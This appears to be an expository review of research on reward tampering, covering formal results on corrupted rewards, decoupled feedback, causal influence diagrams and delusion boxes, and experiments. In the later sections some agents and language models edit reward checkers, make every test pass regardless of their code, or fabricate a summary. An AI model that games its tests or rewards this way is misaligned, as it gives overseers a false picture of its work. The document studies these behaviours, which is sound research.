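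Stuart Armstrong (2020) points out in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* that designing data, such as rewards, to reflect what a user wants doesn't by itself make an agent use the data as evidence of what the user wants. The agent has a fixed procedure that turns data into an estimated reward function. It treats the user's real reward function as just another part of the environment, which matters only through its effect on the data. If the procedure isn't a proper inference about something fixed, the agent may benefit from steering the data so that the procedure produces a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

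In de Font-Reaulx's model, the agent's beliefs settle on the true θ only if the agent's own model is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. He gives the example of an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but sugar produces the reward signal. This agent won't learn to eat well, even with more experience and sound reasoning.

### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how bad misleading signals can be. They give every state s a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function C_s turns the true reward into the observed one:

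observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

In an ordinary state, the function returns the true reward unchanged. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the function returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The robot should maximise true reward, but it sees only the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues measure its failure by regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything would.

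Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption compensates exactly, so the agent observes the same rewards in both.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In one world these are the true rewards, but in the mirror world the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.4 in the kitchen. Staying in the shower is optimal in the first world but loses 0.4 a step in the mirror world, and staying in the kitchen does the reverse. If the robot spends half its time in each room, it loses 0.2 a step in both. No policy can lose less than that in both worlds, because the robot observes the same rewards in either one.

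This isn't very surprising, since a signal that might mean anything carries no information. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the generous assumptions that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. The second agent closely resembles de Font-Reaulx's.

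In the worst case both do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten risky states, of which two may be corrupt, and that after visiting all ten the agent thinks the sixth is best. Its observations are also consistent with the sixth state really being worth 0.1 and the state that looked worst really being worth 1. If so, the agent settles in the sixth state and loses 0.9 on every step from then on. It made the best estimate it could from the rewards it observed, without trying to deceive itself, but the observed rewards for those two states were wrong.

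I think treating reward as evidence can still be useful. The theorem proves that bad worlds exist, not that they are common. An agent that does this can also use any other information it gets about which states are corrupt, but an agent that maximises observed reward would prefer the shower even if it knew about the short circuit.

Everitt and colleagues also show that some randomness helps when no further information is available. A *quantilising* agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and the other assumptions hold, a suitable threshold limits the agent's average loss to about 0.06 a step. The robot probably won't pick the shower because it is choosing among many high-reward states, but it never finds out what the reward stands for.

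### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor doesn't work. It therefore has no other observation to check the false reading against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state receive information about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

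Their smallest example has two states, A and B, whose rewards are either 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the reward the agent observes there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B. If neither state is corrupt, the true rewards are 0 and 1. If A is corrupt, they are 1 and 1, and if B is corrupt, they are 0 and 0, so three possibilities remain. An agent with decoupled feedback receives a report on both states in each state. If it receives the report "A is worth 0 and B is worth 1" in both places, the report must be true, because a false one would require both states to be corrupt.

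More generally, let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. An agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, it can observe that state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q observations, the accurate ones outnumber the corrupt ones, so the majority value is the true reward. Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero.

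Stories can provide feedback of this kind, since people can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations can too, if the agent receives them in a laboratory where its sensors work. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining several sources, and point out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements.

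However, decoupled feedback doesn't refute Cohen's proximal model. The theorem assumes that each state has a true reward and that honest reports agree with it. An agent could still suppose that the goal is to receive favourable reports, from the kitchen and the laboratory as well as the shower. Like the button that cancels misleading rewards, additional sources make this hypothesis more complicated and perhaps less plausible to the agent, but they can't make it inconsistent with the record.

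*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. A supervisor scores actions by how much she approves of them, and the agent learns from the scores without looking further ahead. In the coupled version, she always scores the action the agent is taking. In the decoupled version, she scores a separate *query action* that the algorithm samples.

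Suppose an agent works nine times out of ten and tampers the tenth time. The supervisor would honestly give 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering makes the register read 5. With coupled approval, working earns 1 and tampering earns 5, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the false 5 goes to whichever action the algorithm happened to query. The average scores are

- for working: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4;
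- for tampering: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The false readings contribute the same 0.5 to both averages, so working still scores higher and the agent still learns to work. This holds only if the corruption doesn't depend on the query. If the agent could tamper to raise only the scores of queries about tampering, decoupling would no longer protect it.

The researchers compared these agents with others, including one that received a penalty whenever a neural network detected tampering. They trained the detector on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. They used *REALab* (2020), a simulated world that stores feedback in physical registers. The agent can change its feedback by pushing blocks, sometimes indirectly, so tampering is an ordinary event in the simulation rather than a special action the designers added.

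*REALab* also notes that the platform's blocks offer far fewer ways of tampering than the real world does, and that tampering is less likely because the registers are less closely involved in the agent's task than a human supervisor would be. An agent that passes may therefore still tamper elsewhere. The tests also measure what an agent learns to do with its feedback, so they can't show whether an agent that leaves the blocks alone has understood what the feedback means.

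### Learning what a person wants

An agent can also learn its goal from what people do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the parameters of the reward function. The robot starts out knowing only how probable each setting of them is, and the human knows these probabilities too. Both players always receive the same payoff, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody specifies these behaviors in advance.

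Solving the game is difficult because a plan for the human must specify what she would do for every possible setting of the parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the calculation exponentially smaller by using the fact that she knows everything relevant. The method also allows for humans who don't act perfectly rationally. In larger problems, the human's best strategy includes actions chosen to show the robot what she wants, and the robot does better because it interprets them as teaching.

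A robot in this game has something close to the intention objective, but the parameters stay fixed throughout the game, so the robot can't model a change in what the users want, which it would need to do to follow their changing wishes. If the users want diamonds for an hour and then want rocks, the robot has to treat their new behaviour as further evidence about what they wanted all along. It might eventually bring rocks, or it might conclude that the users are confused.

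Such a robot can go wrong even if, as some researchers have argued, it has no reason to corrupt its evidence because its objective concerns only what the evidence indicates. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a robot and a human can be in either of two rooms. The human can influence where they go next only when they are in room 2. The robot always sees her choose room 2, but half the time they end up in room 1. She may want room 2 and get it only half the time, or she may want room 1 and get it half the time, while a fault in room 2 makes the robot misread her choice. No observation can distinguish these explanations. If the robot believes that faults are rare, it keeps them both in room 2, where she may not want to be.

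Cohen finds the message-and-referent problem here too. The robot might infer that the human acted to get good results, or to have human-like actions recorded in the robot's memory, since every action it has learned from was recorded. A robot that adopted the second explanation would take control of the recording. Cohen concedes that a robot might initially find this explanation less plausible than the corresponding one about reward. Everitt and colleagues also suspect that these robots are less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners, because misleading them takes a more elaborate set-up.

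### What the frog's eye detects

Cohen took the terms "distal" and "proximal" from a philosophical question known as the problem of distal content. In the standard example, certain nerve cells in a frog's visual system respond when a small dark object moves across its field of view, and the frog then snaps at it. The object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The question is whether the signal represents a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or only a pattern of light on the retina.

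This example contains two separate ambiguities. First, flies, food and small dark moving things are found in the same place in an ordinary pond, much as the coin and the right-hand end of the level were in CoinRun. Second, the fly and the pattern of light are at different points on one causal chain, like the box and the camera. More flies in the same pond won't resolve either.

Teleosemantic theories try to resolve them by asking what the signal is for. They hold that what a signal represents depends on its biological function, which depends on how it helped the animal's ancestors to survive. But philosophers who accept this disagree about the frog:

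- Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it put food in their stomachs, so the signal represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.
- Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. Its function is to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, so that is what the signal represents. The pellet has all three features, and the frog's eyes work perfectly even though its lunch is a failure.

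Neander argues that the signal in the frog's visual system represents the object in front of the frog rather than the light, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. By the same reasoning, the reward signal in Cohen's example would represent the number on the box, since the program reads the camera image as a means of reading the box.

Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If every small dark moving thing in the pond is a fly, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark moving things will leave the same number of descendants. Defenders reply that evolution can select for just one of these properties if only that one explains the frogs' success. The frogs survived because flies are food, not because they are dark. This reasoning is awkward when applied to reward. Diamonds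 affect the learning algorithm only through the number in the register, so the number seems to explain the change in the weights. The diamonds instead explain why the designers chose to send the number.

Even if one of these theories is right about the signal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue what the signal represents. On Millikan's view, the pellet-eating frog is mistaken, but it goes on eating pellets. Similarly, an agent's reward signal might represent diamonds while the agent guards the register. A signal's history would influence the agent only if the agent knew and cared about it. An agent that treats reward as evidence might read in the designers' notes that they built the channel to report on diamonds, and then give less probability to the hypothesis that the number itself is what matters. The rewards alone couldn't provide that evidence.

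Fred Dretske's answer comes closest to decoupled feedback. He thought that if a creature has only one way of detecting a distant object, we have no good reason to say it represents the object rather than the nearby stimulus. If it can detect the same object by sight, smell and sound, the detections have the object in common but no single stimulus. One could object that the creature represents "this sight or that smell or that sound". Dretske replied that a creature able to learn can always acquire new ways of detecting the object, so no fixed list of stimuli can be what it represents.

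An agent that learned about diamonds from cameras, users' remarks and stories would meet this condition, and we would naturally say it had a concept of diamonds. But it might still want favourable reports about diamonds, through any channel it had or might later acquire, more than the diamonds themselves.

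## When tampering with the reward pays, and which agents have done it

An agent may aim at the number it receives because it has the signal objective or because, like Cohen's agent with the sheet of paper, it has concluded that nothing else counts. Either way, it has reason to tamper only if it is able to and if tampering would bring more reward than doing the intended task over the time it cares about. In a simple environment, one can calculate whether tampering would bring more. Finding out what trained agents do requires experiments, because training often produces agents that miss the option with the highest reward.

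### Drawing the incentives

Everitt and colleagues do the paper part with *causal influence diagrams*. These have a node for each thing that can vary, and the nodes come in three shapes:

- squares for the agent's decisions;
- lozenges for the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise, which here are the rewards;
- circles for everything else, such as the state of the grid.

A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows the node's value when it decides. The diagram becomes a complete decision problem once we specify, for every circle and diamond, the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. The agent then chooses a policy, which can depend only on the information that reaches its decisions through dotted arrows.

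An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Because causes work only along the arrows, the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a node X only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through X to a reward. If every path from X to a reward passes through a later decision by the agent, its only possible reason to influence X is to get better information. For example, wiping its lens helps a robot move diamonds only by letting it choose its next push more wisely.

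In the ordinary gridworld, an action A₁ affects the next reward R₂ by one route. It changes the state S₂, for instance by moving a diamond, and the state determines the reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

The reward rule doesn't appear here, because the ordinary model treats it as a fixed piece of arithmetic. Everitt and colleagues add nodes for the parts of the reward process that an agent might be able to reach. Let θ₂ be the settings of the rule at step 2, O₂ the information that the rule receives, and V₂ the way that information depends on the grid, such as whether something covers the camera. There are now two further routes:

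- A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, which is tampering with the reward function, or rule;
- A₁ → V₂ → O₂ → R₂, which is tampering with the rule's inputs.

### Two gridworlds with something to tamper with

The gridworld where the rule wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user also has a square for each of the settings θ_diamond and θ_rock. Standing on a square flips its setting between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward flips θ_diamond once, so that both settings are +1. It avoids the user, who would set θ_rock to −1, and then gathers both diamonds and rocks. A goal area containing one diamond and one rock is worth 0 under the intended rule but 2 under the altered one.

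Everitt and colleagues count walking around the user as tampering, just like flipping a setting. The designers hoped that the reward rule would end up correct, which depended on the agent letting the user correct the rule and leaving the settings alone. Tampering means causing a condition like these to fail. An ordinary Markov decision process is therefore not enough to identify tampering. Someone also has to explain, for example, that the number stored in the θ_diamond square is part of the reward rule.

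In a third gridworld, the agent can't change the reward rule, which counts only the diamonds in the agent's latest four-square view of the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fakes stay there as the agent moves. The policy that earns the most reward is to fill the view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area, so that the rule counts four diamonds when the grid contains only one.

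Here an engineer who compared the rule's code with a backup copy would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem she would have to check how the view relates to the grid, which is harder because she can run a program on any input but can't set up the world however she likes. The agent does have a reason not to fake the view. It shares its camera with the rule, so the fakes also hide the real grid from the agent, which may need to see where it is going. If the rule had its own camera, the agent could cover it without blocking its own view.

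An agent with the signal objective has a reason for both kinds of tampering. An agent with the rule objective has no reason to flip the settings if it judges by the settings in force when it chooses. But it may well have a reason to fake the view, since the unaltered rule scores a view full of fake diamonds highly. That depends on whether the agent takes the rule to score views or the diamonds that the views are supposed to show. It is therefore hard to tell whether an agent that fakes its inputs has the rule objective or the signal objective, while an agent that rewrites the rule is easier to classify.

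### Why a path proves so little

If no path runs from the agent's decisions through θ to a reward, the agent can't raise its reward by changing θ, however clever it is. But a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another, and the actual probabilities can make the effect zero. Everitt and colleagues mention a rule that already gives every state the maximum reward. The path through θ is still in the diagram, but the agent gains nothing by using it. The incentive also disappears if the nearest settings square is six steps away and the episode ends in five, even though the arrows are the same. This is why Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent "may have an instrumental goal" to tamper.

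A diagram that shows no path for tampering is also only as reliable as its assumptions. For example, the diagrams usually assume that the rule is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the rule, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate, and the diagram would need an arrow for that effect. Given these limits, the method is most useful to designers, who can look for agents whose diagrams lack paths for tampering.

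### A case where tampering must pay

To prove that tampering pays, one needs numbers as well as arrows. Africa and Ting consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1, calculated from what it observes rather than from the true state. They assume that

1. one action, w, always produces an observed reward of 1;
2. every action that works on the task produces an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1;
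3. the agent can take w in every state.

A reward that arrives t steps later is weighted by γ^t, where γ is less than 1. The *dominance lemma* compares two agents in the same state, one that takes w and one that works on the task, assuming both act optimally afterwards. The agent that takes w is ahead by at least 1 − r.

The proof takes a few lines. An agent that always takes w collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

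No policy can collect more, because no reward exceeds 1, so this is the best possible total from any state. An agent that works on the task now gets at most r for this step. From the next step on it gets at most the best possible total, which counts for γ/(1 − γ) because it starts one step later. The difference is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r.

With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always tampers gets a return of 10. It gets at most 9.8 if it starts tampering at the second step, and at most 8 if it never tampers.

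This result depends heavily on the assumptions, especially the third, which in effect says that nobody ever stops the agent. Suppose instead that people notice the first time it tampers and set its reward to 0 from then on. Tampering immediately is now worth 1 in total, while honest work that earns 0.8 a step is still worth 8. Honest work beats immediate tampering whenever r is greater than 1 − γ, so a patient agent that expects to be caught should work honestly. This is why Cohen's argument needs the agent to gain lasting control over its reward, not just reach the camera.

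The lemma also implies that the better an agent is at its task, the less it gains by tampering. An agent that can earn 0.99 per step without tampering gains only 0.01 per step by tampering, while one that can earn almost nothing gains nearly 1.

### Models that mark their own work

The self-grading models in Africa and Ting's experiment had an action like w, because giving themselves full marks always gave a reward of 1, however bad the answer. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of each task. The experiment measured the accuracy of summaries by how closely their wording matched a reference summary.

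On summaries, Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they were the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so control over the reward explains about 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20 when the grades were the reward. When the grades had no effect on the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and sums.

Africa and Ting suspect that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work earns the least reward there. Their explanation fits the lemma. An outside grader gave Llama's summaries about 0.20, so full marks earned about 0.8 more than an honest grade. But three tasks are too few to rule out other explanations. The lemma explains the grades better than the poor summaries, since a good summary with full marks would have earned just as much.

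Llama's summaries were worse than those of the model with the outside grader, and an outcome or intention objective would have given Llama no reason to let its summaries get worse. The rule and signal objectives fit the result equally well, because the only rule was that the grade is the reward. But the experiment doesn't show that Llama had any of the four objectives, since the updates would have raised its grades even if it had no concept of a grade.

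### Agents that relieved their needs and never reached the goal

The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* played DoorKey, a small grid game in which a character has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earned 1 − 0.9t/640. The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little at every step and fell when the agent met it. D, the sum of the squares of the needs, started at 0.75. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in D, which was negative if D had risen.

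Some agents could also press a button that set all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because the rule still rewards a fall in D but D no longer reflects anything the agent has done in the game.

Across four settings, the agents learned to solve the game in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In another game, KeyCorridor, they learned to solve it in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

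This looks like the famous experiment in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a lever and forgot to eat. But the rewards don't bear that out. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards for relief add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The sum telescopes, meaning that everything between the first and last terms cancels. D can't be negative, so the total is at most D₀, which is 0.75, and one press at the start earns all of it.

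Further presses bring the agent no net reward. Suppose each need grows by 1/160 per step and the agent waits 16 steps before pressing again. Each need has then reached 0.1, so D is 0.03. The agent lost 0.03 in reward while the needs were growing, and the press only restores it. If later rewards count for less, the agent ends up with a small net loss. The dominance lemma doesn't apply, because it assumes that tampering gives the maximum reward every time.

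An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75. An agent that presses the button and then reaches the goal earns much more. The paper checks this on 200 layouts of DoorKey, where the shortest solution typically took 17 steps. At the experiment's growth rates, the best solutions used one or two presses and earned at least 1.46 after discounting on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

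The agents didn't behave as if they were pursuing relief or anything else, even though they collected more than 90% of the available 0.75. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.95. In the four settings with the button, the median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94, so the agents were acting almost at random. When the needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6% or 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from a random agent.

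A random agent in a 640-step episode presses the button about 91 times and probably gets most of the relief without learning anything. The paper suggests that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but it didn't test this explanation. The logs are consistent with it. In 77 runs the agent reached the goal by chance at some point and failed later, and it had partly learned to get there in only 7 of them. In the other 70 it had never learned to reach the goal, so it hadn't given that up for the button.

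A charge for each press changed the outcome, as 20 runs at each price in one setting show:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the game | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The effect was larger than expected. The preregistered prediction was that about 3 of 20 runs would solve the game at a cost of 0.1, but 11 of 20 did with no artificial needs.

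The experiment can't distinguish between the four objectives, because each would lead a competent agent to the goal. Reaching the goal was what the designer wanted, was the outcome the reward was meant to track, scored highly under the rule, and produced the biggest number. As in CoinRun, the agents did something that none of the four predicts. An engineer who saw the 2 out of 80, but not the calculation of how much reward solving the task would have earned, could easily have concluded that these agents valued their reward signal.

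The designer had chosen those needs by hand. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, instead had a computer try 240 combinations of needs and select one that helped agents learn two games. The selected combination worked well in DoorKey, where the agents' success rate averaged 0.829 over the whole of training. When a free reset button was added, the average fell to 0.136, below that of agents trained on the task reward alone. The button had been absent during the search, so the search could not select for resistance to it. Metoyer had predicted the collapse because pressing the button at the start would yield about 0.64 in reward.

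### Language models with access to the reward

A language model has already learned what tests and scores are when reinforcement learning begins, so it might tamper with its reward on purpose. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that invited increasingly blatant specification gaming, then tested them in a setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. Occasionally a model did so, although the training had never rewarded it. This is the experiment that Turner cites, and he counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials.

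Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems released up to mid-2025. They graded the evidence on reward hacking, including the step from simple gaming to tampering, "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and not the likelihood of the danger. The tampering persisted despite standard countermeasures, but it was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions.

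If the models had had a settled signal objective and understood their access, they should have rewritten the reward function nearly every time, unless they feared being caught. The low rate of tampering is therefore evidence against such an objective. The few cases that did occur are harder to interpret. They don't fit an outcome objective, or a rule objective directed at the rule then in force. But a handful of cases in many thousands of episodes could as easily come from a habit of cheating learned in training as from a signal objective.

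Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a well-known set of gridworlds into text. In one of them, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket to alter its own observations so that every tomato looks watered. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, while a hidden score depends on how many are actually watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward but 3.4 on the hidden score, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.7 and 3.6. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which averaged 7.8 and 3.8, and the Instruct version had no gap, averaging 5.0 on both.

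The models had no training in these gridworlds, and the prompts told them nothing about the goal, the rewards or the bucket, so a model may have used the bucket without knowing that it affected a score. The best model also got only about a quarter of the available observed reward. Such scores can be misleading. In another gridworld, which tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. The tomato scores show that some models ended up with false observations, but they don't show which of the four objectives the models had.

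Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, though not on the tomatoes. In a boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow that gave points. Their observed reward settled at about 22, while the hidden score, for completing laps, ended near 0. This is specification gaming, not tampering, but the cause resembles the one proposed for the DoorKey agents. The models found an easy source of reward at once and never tried the alternative that would have given them more, even in observed reward. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor more precise credit assignment helped in the gridworlds where the researchers tried them.

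### Training that rewards tampering

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in a setting where they could tamper with either the reward rule or its inputs. The task was to combine given numbers into a target number. One file stated the problem and another checked the solution. A model could tamper with the rule by editing the checker, or with its inputs by editing the stated problem. Either way, it got full reward. A separate calculation, not used in training, recorded whether it had solved the original problem.

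Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper, and the rest got better at arithmetic. The researchers then trained the models that had not tampered to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and because the researchers kept every solution that passed the check, as is common practice, about 1.2% of the examples contained tampering. Several of the models trained on these examples began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and some abandoned correct solutions to do so, but Llama-3.1-8B never tampered.

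The two models that the researchers examined most closely tampered in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the contaminated examples, tampered on 96.3% of problems, always by altering the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained only with reinforcement learning, tampered on 60.7%, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The 7-billion-parameter model could have the signal objective or just a habit of tampering. It looks at first like the best example so far of an agent with the signal objective, because it gets its reward by replacing the rule, which an agent trying to do well by the existing rule would not do. But training repeatedly rewarded this behaviour, so a habit would explain it equally well. The model also sticks to one method, the kind it had seen in the examples, which looks more like a routine than a search for reward by any means. To find out, the researchers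 would have to change what leads to reward, as a psychologist does by moving the water in a maze. For instance, they could let the model learn that altering the checker no longer affects its reward, and see whether it stops.

Testing a model on a broader range of tasks gives a better chance of telling whether it is seeking reward or repeating a learned routine. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks with exploitable rewards. They designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found a way to make every test report success, whatever code they had written. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before it began.

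Both models also cheated more than before on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess environment. But they would try the first exploit they found and then stop, even if it failed. In a maze task, a model could find and exploit the reward function by exploring the files. The models rarely looked, though they succeeded when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had taught the models a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They add that the models may have lacked the ability to do better, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration.

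In one variation on this experiment, the researchers added a prompt partway through training that forbade any manipulation of the tests in the strongest terms. Cheating dropped for a while and then returned, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the prohibition. This counts against the intention objective, because a model aiming to do what its developers intended would have stopped once the prompt made their wishes clear. The outcome objective also fits badly, since the models often left the programming undone. A rule objective, a signal objective and a collection of habits all remain possible for the tasks that resembled training. The failure to look for the reward function in the maze counts against a signal objective that extends much beyond those tasks.

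Other researchers have seen reward hacking spread further. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant exploits its grading, and that the models then carried out more serious exploits in new tasks. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on the company's real coding environments. The model learned to hack, and it also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Kimi and GPT-OSS scored close to zero on the same tests of wider misconduct, with one exception that was already present in Kimi before training. Nobody had told these two models about the hacks beforehand. Yudelson and Ivanov think this may be part of the explanation, because documents about hacks could encourage a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character.

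When tasks aren't deliberately made vulnerable, most exploits are gaming rather than tampering. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. All four exploited their instructions more often after training, by between 32% and 170%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that one was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. This behaviour doesn't fit the intention objective. It fits both the rule and signal objectives, because the invented summary satisfied the unaltered scoring program and so also raised the score.

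None of these language-model studies meets all of Turner's conditions for a reward optimiser. *Countdown-Code* comes close to meeting two, because its 3-billion-parameter model learned from reinforcement alone to change what the checker read, but only on a single kind of puzzle. Kimi and GPT-OSS faced a much wider range of tasks, but their reward-seeking weakened as the tasks became less familiar.

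## Objectives that score predicted states of the world

An agent that tampers on purpose does so because it ranks plans by the reward signal it expects to receive. Since 2007, several researchers have proposed that an agent instead predict what each plan would do to the world and score that prediction with the function it has now. If a plan includes rewriting that function, the agent still scores the plan with the unmodified version.

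Everitt and colleagues write out both objectives for an agent that chooses at step k of an episode ending at step m. Here R(S_t; θ_t) is the reward for the state at step t, S_t, under the rule's settings at that step, θ_t.

| Standard agent | Agent that scores predictions |
|---|---|
| Sum of R(S_t; θ_t) for t = k+1 to m | Sum of R(S_t; θ_k) for t = k+1 to m |

The formulas differ in one subscript. Suppose the gridworld agent could rewrite the rule so that every step earned 100, wherever the diamond was. The standard agent would expect 100 a step, so it would rewrite the rule. The other agent would predict the same future but score it with the present rule. Even if it knows that its register would read 100, it doesn't include that reading in its sum, and it would score the future at 0 a step because there would be no diamond in the goal area.

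### Utility functions inside the agent

Daniel Dewey described agents of this kind in 2011. A reinforcement learner treats the source of its reward as a black box and tries to predict its output. Dewey's *observation-utility maximiser* contains its own utility function, which assigns a value to any history of actions and observations, and uses it to evaluate the histories it predicts. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, an advanced reinforcement learner works against every strategy for preventing wireheading, but with an observation-utility agent "the problem vanishes".

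Designers who can't write down the right utility function can give the agent a range of candidates, each with a probability, and let it learn which is correct. But an agent that learns its utility function from people could then have a reason to give them a drug that makes its job easier.

There is also a gap in the protection, because the agent may be able to fake its observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent chooses an action and also a small program. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends, and the agent receives the result. Ring and Orseau consider four ideal agents and ask which would use the box:

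- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation. It programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with each step it takes. It fakes the observations if that is quicker.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
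- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

The agents don't need to be certain that the box exists. If the reinforcement learner can get an average reward of 0.8 a step without the box, it will use the box by the time it is 83% sure. This bound is cautious because it assumes that the agent would get no reward for trying to use a box that wasn't there. If the goal-seeking agent needs ten steps to reach its goal but only four to fake reaching it with the box, a 1 in 64 chance that the box exists is enough.

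The goal-seeking agent matters most for Dewey's proposal. Nobody sends it a reward, and it calculates its own utility with a fixed function of its observations, yet it still uses the box. Putting the function inside the agent protects the function but not its inputs. The knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended, but it isn't much use to someone who wants diamonds moved. (Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because most of them fall short of full proofs.)

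*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) argues that an agent should calculate utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then computes utility from the states in that model. People seem to do something similar. Someone whose dogs are out of sight can believe that they are resting in the kitchen, and be content because of that belief. If the owner watched a film, they would treat its scenes as make-believe and wouldn't revise any beliefs about the dogs.

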